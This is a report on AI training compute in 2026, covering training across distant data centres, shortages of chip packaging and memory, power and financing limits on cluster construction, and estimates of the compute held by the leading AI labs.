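Epoch AI worked through an extreme case, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 3.7 million Blackwell chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, 100 days of training would leave about 4.8 seconds per step. The sites form a ring of 4,800 kilometres, which light in a fibre covers in 24 milliseconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the updates the sites exchange at each step come to about 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10^15 bits). A link of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites would carry them in 190 milliseconds.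 The whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, so the run would be less than 5% longer even if communication and arithmetic never overlapped.

The network's capacity of six petabits a second would be 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, excluding chips.

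WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) describes a smaller existing link of this kind between two data centres of the cloud company WhiteFiber. They are 83 kilometres apart, and the link carries 136 terabits a second with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. If that speed is available in each direction, the adjustments for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, at 16 bits each, would cross in about 0.19 seconds. The delay due to distance hardly matters for an exchange that happens once per step, but it would greatly slow expert parallelism, adding 0.4 milliseconds each way to exchanges that take about 0.2 milliseconds inside a GB200 rack.

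Distance also makes congestion harder to control. *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim, 2026) explains that even a tiny loss of data can leave expensive chips waiting. When a receiver signals that it is overloaded, the sender can't react until the signal arrives, and data already in the fibre keep coming. Over 83 kilometres at full speed, that adds up to about 14 gigabytes, so the switches need large buffers. Haim works for DriveNets, which supplied the network. Neither DriveNets's account nor WhiteFiber's gives the speed of an actual training run.

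Evidence from the labs is stronger for short distances. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested split training on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans to train across distant regions. Meta's Prometheus connects several buildings in New Albany, and Lee and colleagues write that its chips work as a single machine, which Meta plans to expand to about a million chips. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe the longer-distance networks Meta has built between sites in a region.

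Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power. Every extra link could fail, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A single campus also makes it easier to change the training method, since a future method might need much more communication.

### Training over slow connections

Without dedicated fibre, sites have to exchange far less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over home connections of 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years.

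DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine their total changes, update the shared model and start again from it. Exchanging every 500 steps needs a five-hundredth of the bandwidth of exchanging after every step. Sending the changes as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reduces the traffic further.

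The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the loss grows with the number of copies. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. From their results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold penalty, although that is far beyond the range tested. A company with a few large data centres would lose much less than a network of thousands of volunteers.

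A newer version also removes the need for sites to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional exchanges. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, training was productive 88% of the time, compared with 27% for ordinary data parallelism. Average accuracy in real tests was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Google could also mix two generations of its chips in one run. The method looks practical for a large company, but 12 billion parameters is small by frontier standards.

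Groups that train over the public internet have reached larger models with much less compute. According to 0G, which promotes a rival method called DiLoCoX, Covenant-72B is a finished 72-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) covers DiLoCoX experiments with 107 billion parameters over links of one gigabit a second. In both cases the software had to cope with slow links, but participants still needed powerful hardware. Each Covenant-72B contributor held the whole model, and so had to provide eight B200s, which rent for about $50 an hour.

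Orion-100B avoided that requirement by splitting the layers of a 100-billion-parameter model across individual A100 chips. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B*, the developer's own account, that compressing each stage's output 64-fold let 48 chips in five US data centres train at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. But the developer stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, mainly to save money. The run used about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the estimate for Grok 4.

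At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this growth will continue, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips.

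Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across clusters. Chips that generate attempts need a new copy of the parameters only occasionally, and can use a version that is a few training steps old. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used more than 800 machines this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model. As labs put more of their training compute into generating attempts, a smaller share of it has to be in one cluster.

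### Are giant clusters worth the trouble?

*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) argues that giant training clusters were largely a mistake. Lockwood, who worked on such clusters at Microsoft before moving to the data-storage company VAST, describes the argument as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion. It starts from GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI trained on a huge new Microsoft cluster. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at 15 times GPT-4o's price per token and had shut the model down by July. By contrast, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Lockwood infers was trained on a smaller and older cluster, was a success.

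Lockwood adds that a run on thousands of untested chips needs specialists around the clock and may fail after weeks of work. In a couple of dozen recent production runs Lockwood had data on, developers trained moderately sized models for hours or days on moderately sized clusters. Lockwood says Microsoft and Amazon are still completing giant sites mostly because of sunk costs, since they planned the sites years ago, when larger models seemed the surest way forward.

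The cost of serving GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence now than it was in 2025. Lockwood estimates from GPT-4.5's price that one copy needed about 120 H100s, or 15 servers. Together those chips have 9.6 terabytes of memory, less than the 13.4 terabytes in one GB200 rack. A model of that size could therefore run within a rack, using only NVLink, and avoid the slow traffic between servers that made GPT-4.5 so expensive.

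Sunk costs also don't explain Meta's Prometheus cluster. Its New Albany site was still an ordinary data centre for web traffic in October 2024. Meta converted the site after OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model, then trained Muse Wonder there, and is now adding Vera Rubin racks. Meta could be making the same mistake as Microsoft, but a half-built site can't be the reason.

Lockwood sees a use for giant clusters in finishing runs sooner, and suggests that a month's training on 10,000 chips would take three days on 100,000. This speedup holds only while the batch stays well below the critical size. If the smaller cluster already used a tenth of the critical batch size, and the batch grew with the number of chips, the larger cluster would need 82% more text and take about five and a half days. The time saved can still be worthwhile. Repeating a run the size of Grok 4's at 8 bits and 30%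 utilisation would take 40,000 Blackwell chips 96 days, while 400,000 could do it in about 10 if the batch stayed small enough.

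## What limits the building of clusters

A cluster of 400,000 Blackwell chips uses as much electricity as a large city, and its chips and memory come from a few factories that take years to build. A shortage at any step can delay the whole cluster, and in late 2026 there were shortages at several steps at once.

### Wafers and packaging

TSMC makes the dies for Nvidia's chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Processing a wafer takes roughly three months, but adding capacity takes much longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a major factory upgrade takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get the machines, and that a new factory takes four to five years.

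TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which covers its October earnings call. New factories for the 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses, should start production in 2027 and 2028. Until then, TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still saw a large gap between demand and supply, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). He couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

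The finished dies then go to packaging, where TSMC's CoWoS process joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so closely that the chip can read several terabytes a second. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, when Nvidia and Apple took most of TSMC's advanced capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now produces some with five times the area of the largest die its machines can print, and at most 16 of those fit on a wafer.

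Packaging lines are quicker to expand than chip factories. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that the wait for equipment is seven to nine months or more. The title's figure of 200,000 wafers a month is market talk. The price increase that Tom's Hardware reported in late October, in *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, is also market talk, and TSMC had not confirmed it.

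### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. All three had sold most or all of their 2027 output by the end of October 2026.

According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK Hynix told investors that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. It has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years and with deposits. Samsung's HBM for 2027 is also sold out, and the company expects supply to stay tight in 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Micron has committed more than 75% of its 2027 output across all types of memory and expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *"내년 물량 75% 벌써 찼다"…마이크론이 본 '메모리 품귀'의 끝*.

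Memory makers benefit when customers believe in a shortage, and customers who fear one may order the same memory from more than one supplier. The "more than twice" figure may therefore overstate what they would buy. But the deposits and the memory makers' profits suggest that the shortage is real. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.1 billion on third-quarter revenue of $78.1 billion. The company could hardly earn that 80% margin in a well-supplied market.

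New memory supply is slow to arrive because manufacturers must build a clean room before they can install machines. Much of Micron's current investment goes into buildings that won't add output until 2028. Each new generation of HBM also uses more wafer area for the same capacity, so output grows more slowly than investment.

Chip designers have started to adapt. Some of SK Hynix's customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of 8. The same number of dies then makes 50% more stacks, enough for more accelerators with less memory each. (Larger dies in the next generation will make up part of the loss.)

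The memory shortage also hurts other buyers. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall in both 2026 and 2027.

### Racks, buildings and installation

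Server manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Supermicro assemble the racks. Unreliable copper backplanes caused trouble at this step in 2025, but assembly was probably not the main bottleneck by late 2026. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year, so the assemblers must have increased their output quickly.

Constructing the building usually takes longer than installing the racks. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that, according to Epoch AI, very large sites take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI's estimates allow 150 days between a finished roof and the first working chips, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. It estimates a later start date for the chips if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is still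 missing.

Power and cooling equipment can also have long lead times. Anton McGonnell, an executive at the chip company SambaNova, puts them at 18 to 24 months (quoted in Anthony, 2026, *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*). SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for existing buildings, so it gains from delays to new ones. Even with those lead times, builders who order early can meet a two-year schedule.

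The fastest well-documented project is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images to date the site's growth and matches them to chip counts in a SpaceX securities filing. "IT power" is the capacity needed for the computing equipment, excluding the building's cooling.

| Date | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
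| February 2025 | 0 (land clearing) | 0 | 0 | – |
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | – | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

The first 110,000 chips were running within eight months, but the site already had a large building. Adding the other 330,000 took another eight.

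### The power of a site

The first Colossus 2 cluster needed 239 megawatts for 110,000 GB200 chips, which gives a realistic power budget of 2.17 kilowatts per chip. This is more than the 1.67 kilowatts per chip for a 120-kilowatt GB200 rack, because a cluster also needs network switches, storage and other servers.

A site also needs power for cooling and electrical losses. Engineers measure this overhead by power-usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Total site power is therefore 2.6 to 3.0 kilowatts per chip.

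| | 100,000 GB200 chips | 400,000 GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Racks only | 167 MW | 667 MW |
| All computing equipment | 217 MW | 869 MW |
| Whole site, PUE 1.2 | 261 MW | 1,043 MW |
| Whole site, PUE 1.4 | 304 MW | 1,217 MW |

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is almost the same size as the larger example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 824 megawatts of IT power for 1 November 2026, 5% below the 869 megawatts in the table. It also lists about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 400,000 Blackwell chips. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With a PUE of 1.4, the whole site would need about 1,150 megawatts at its peak, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average.

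In November, Epoch AI ranked Abilene third in IT power among the sites it tracks. Colossus 2 was second, and the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was first with 1,037 megawatts.

### Grid connections and on-site generation

Few grids can supply a new gigawatt customer at short notice, so developers increasingly install their own generators. The Abilene site draws on the Texas grid but also has gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts. Crusoe, the developer, built them in 13 months, according to the energy-data company Cleanview. Large power plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have been to get faster approval.

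Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That share is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, as much as nearly 40 sites like Abilene would use running at full power day and night.

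The IEA sees delays in grid connections as a limit on growth, alongside shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and some will never be built.

Local politics can also stop a site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, where one Stargate site is under way, and opposition to another site in Michigan. OpenAI also pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene.

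### Does every tenfold increase add a year?

In the 2025 essay with the factory estimates, Epoch AI argued that these delays would slow the growth of compute. Larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

| What a lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
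| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by about four and a half years from $30 million to $300 billion, or roughly one year for each of the four tenfold increases.

Longer lead times alone would delay a project only once. The argument also assumes that investors will fund a thousandfold expansion in stages, paying for each stage only after they see what the models from the previous one earn. Each delay would then push back every later stage.

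OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have $1 trillion worth after about 5.3 years, around 2030. Epoch AI's projection with lead times is 2035, and a simple calculation gives the same result. After n steps of 2.2-fold growth, compute has grown by 0.34n powers of ten, so a step that used to take one year takes 1 + 0.34n years. Adding up the steps gives

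T ≈ n + 0.17n² = 5.3 + 4.9 ≈ 10 years.

Epoch AI allowed that the effect might be half as large, which would move the date to about 2033.

Construction has since gone faster than the table suggests. Colossus 2 reached a cost of $35.8 billion in under 16 months, whereas the table implies two to three years. Epoch AI had expected Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but now projects 1.6 gigawatts of IT power there in 2028. Abilene roughly kept to its two-year schedule. TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre factory in October 2026 and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later, although planning must have begun before the announcement.

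Investors have also acted before seeing results. Customers have paid deposits on five-year memory contracts, and TSMC is building for demand in 2028. The essay did name shorter lead times as a possible objection, citing the first Colossus, which was built in 122 days.

Projections for the next two years give somewhat more support to the argument for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times the current record after about 18 months, a doubling time of 16 months. Epoch AI also projects that computing capacity will rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling every ten months instead of every seven.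 These projections include only known projects, so another one built as quickly as Colossus 2 could still exceed them. A slowdown by 2028 is plausible, but a five-year delay looks too pessimistic on the evidence so far.

### Money

Colossus 2 and Abilene cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The Information cites a higher estimate from Jensen Huang of up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. At $50 billion per gigawatt, meeting that demand would cost $7.8 trillion.

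Annual spending is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In the United States, investment in data centres, hardware and networking doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings or raise outside money.

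Companies building clusters have mostly borrowed the money. Reuters (November 2026) reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing means companies in the same supply chain fund one another's purchases, for example when a chip supplier invests in a customer that then buys its chips. If one of them can't pay, the losses spread to the others. The Bank also thought share prices looked high on some measures, even after recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

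Analysts disagree on whether money is already the main limit. The Information says it is, in its introduction to a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These cloud companies rent out chips and need outside capital to buy them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier labs. Both views can be true, because a lender may refuse a small cloud company and still fund a site for a leading lab or one of the largest technology companies.

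Funding can also fall faster than manufacturing capacity. SK Hynix's shares fell by about half from their mid-year peak as investors feared that AI spending would slow, even though its customers were asking for twice its output. In October, SK Hynix postponed the stock-market listing of its American subsidiary Solidigm.

### Which limit mattered when

If chips are the main limit, finished buildings wait for racks. If power or construction is, companies have chips they can't plug in.

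Packaging was the limit in 2023. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September that the company was short of CoWoS packaging capacity, not chips. Supply remained tight in 2024, when TSMC made one to two million H100s and buyers waited for months.

During 2025 the bottleneck shifted towards data-centre sites. In November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company risked having chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. In 2026 memory also became scarce, while packaging and 3-nanometre wafers remained in short supply.

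Sources disagree about which of these limits was tightest in late 2026. A Stanford course page lists energy, based on estimates that energy capacity grows 15% a year and chip production 45%. But total AI compute has recently more than doubled each year, so energy can't have limited its growth to 15%. Compute can grow faster than energy capacity because AI companies can take a larger share of existing electricity and each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

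Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues instead that power won't be the main limit. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his arguments, the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades, so wafers and memory will be the limits by 2030. The IEA's projection works out to about 12 gigawatts of extra average demand a year worldwide. If Patel's figure is right, power would limit particular sites and regions rather than the whole industry.

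The suppliers' evidence mostly favours Patel. TSMC sent its own staff to check construction and power at American data centres, and Wei said the results were good. SK Hynix expects cloud companies' secured power capacity to more than double in 2027, while their capital spending grows by more than 60%. Both companies want to reassure investors that customers will be able to install their products. But the move to shorter memory stacks is stronger evidence, because a customer with too little power for its chips would have no reason to accept less memory per chip to build more chips.

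## How much compute the leading labs have and how it shapes their plans

At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute together had about 6 million H100-equivalents, probably less than half of the world total. Epoch AI published estimates for all five in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) in May and revised them in September. The estimates cover the compute each lab uses for research, training and serving, regardless of who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

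The table gives H100-equivalents. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division that develops Meta's most advanced models.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025, May estimate | End of 2025, September estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | about 1.7 million | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | just under 2 million | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | over 1 million | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
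| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | less than OpenAI | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 203,000 | 600,000–700,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has the highest central estimate, but its range overlaps so much with DeepMind's that either could have been first.

### From gigawatts to chips

Of the five leading labs, only OpenAI has published its total compute capacity over time. Measured in electrical power, it reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

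To convert power into compute, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the rented chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of about three months for installation. It allows 1.45 kilowatts for each H100 and 2.09 for each GB200 chip, including a share of the other computing equipment. A megawatt can therefore run 688 H100s, or 478 GB200 chips, which count as 1,210 H100s.

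| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,743,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 515 | 643 | 917 |

Compute grew faster than power over two years, 17-fold against 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, with about 1,040 H100-equivalents of compute per megawatt. That ratio is consistent with two-thirds of the new power going to GB200 chips and the rest to H100s.

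Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures leave out cooling and electrical losses. If the figures include those losses, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Spending provides a separate estimate of OpenAI's compute. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the rental prices of the time, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000. As a result, the estimated growth in OpenAI's compute in 2025 is 3.2-fold based on spending and 4.5-fold based on power.

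### Estimating the other four

The main figure for Anthropic's compute comes from its competitor OpenAI, which estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwell chips. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, but Anthropic's spending points to an even lower figure. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity was 74% of OpenAI's according to the memo. Anthropic may have spent less per gigawatt because it added most of its capacity late in the year, or because its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper.

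For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69% of them were already running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which gives

5.0 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million.

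The two guesses explain why DeepMind has the widest range in the table. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but it also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements for billions of people. Epoch AI attributes about half of the chips in operation to Meta's frontier lab, plus a small amount of rented compute.

SpaceXAI's figure is the most reliable because SpaceX has published chip counts. Colossus 1, its older site in Memphis, had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 GB200 chips. Together these chips equal 554,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adds about 60,000 for other sites and rented chips.

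All these figures depend on what counts as a lab's own compute. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on other companies' clouds, so its estimate already includes them.

### Why the labs' growth has to slow

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but buyers had not yet installed all of them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the labs used 51%. The labs therefore probably, though not certainly, used less than half of the running compute. The rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers, recommendation systems at Google and Meta, and models for images, biology and robotics.

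The leading labs have been growing partly by taking a larger share of this total. World AI compute tripled in 2025, while that of the five labs roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI illustrates what happens if OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20% of the total and both growth rates continue:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two labs reach 40% of the supply after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. All five labs together, starting from 38%, would need the entire supply after 3.4 years, in the first half of 2029. They can't get all of it, since Google and Meta won't give up the systems that bring in their advertising revenue, so growth would have to slow before then.

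After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, chipmakers would have to produce four times as much new compute each year as the year before. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would still have to triple annually. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029, around 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

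Progress could continue even if growth slowed. With flat spending, companies would still add better chips every year, but a lab could no longer count on having four times as much compute for its next generation of models.

### Growth and rentals in 2026

The labs kept growing quickly this year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In May, some outside forecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. OpenAI internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027.

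SpaceX has changed its role the most. It now rents out much of the compute at its two Memphis sites, which had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, starting in October, for 110,000 chips, and the AI start-up Reflection has a contract for $150 million a month. Subtracting Colossus 1 and Google's chips from the mid-2026 total would leave SpaceXAI with about 840,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 reduces that further.

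Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company. Its decision to rent from a competitor is strong evidence that chips were scarce.

### Experiments, final runs and users

Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 research budget, combined with the company's reported cloud bills, shows roughly how one lab divides its compute.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | – |
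| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | – |
| All research and development | $5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |

The serving figures are approximate because they are the total minus research spending. Spending on serving users appears to have grown more than fourfold in 2025, and spending on research by about 60%. Research compute grew faster than research spending because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. If research's share of OpenAI's chips at the end of each year matched its share of spending, research compute roughly tripled, from about 280,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents.

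Final training runs took only 7% of the total in 2024, but they need many chips at once. If OpenAI had done them all within three months, they would have occupied about 28% of its average stock of chips during that time. Experiments are easier to postpone or shrink. A lab with a sudden increase in users therefore has to take chips from its researchers, limit what users can do, or rent more chips.

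Anthropic put more into research than into serving in 2025. Neither it nor OpenAI has published a comparable split for 2026.

### Usage caps and Colossus 1

Shortages have already changed when labs release models and how much people can use them. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had wanted to include the $20 plan at the same time but was out of GPUs. OpenAI added tens of thousands of chips and extended the release the following week. A month later it temporarily limited image generation because demand was overloading its chips.

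Anthropic had a longer compute shortage in early 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the spring, and it had to ration access, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its coding agent, in any five-hour period, and lowered that limit at busy times for its Pro and Max plans.

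In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the deal provides more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity within a month. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its paid plans, stopped reducing them at busy times, and let developers send more requests to its Claude Opus models.

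Anthropic was probably already planning its caps around expected deliveries, since it raised them before it had all the new chips. It also credited other recent compute deals, so Colossus 1 can't account for the whole increase.

There are two explanations for why SpaceX had a whole site to spare, and both could be true. Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. A site that is hard to use in a large training run can still serve users well, since each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips.

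Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, for capacity at both Colossus sites, according to the SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total, which is more than six times Anthropic's entire cloud bill for 2025.

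Anthropic has since rented much more. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a filing on 10 November put Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion by 2029. The monthly cost should reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which it expected to do in December. If the chips Google rents from SpaceX are Blackwells, Google pays about $11.50 per chip-hour, or $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100-equivalents, not far below the total Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

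### The price of commitment

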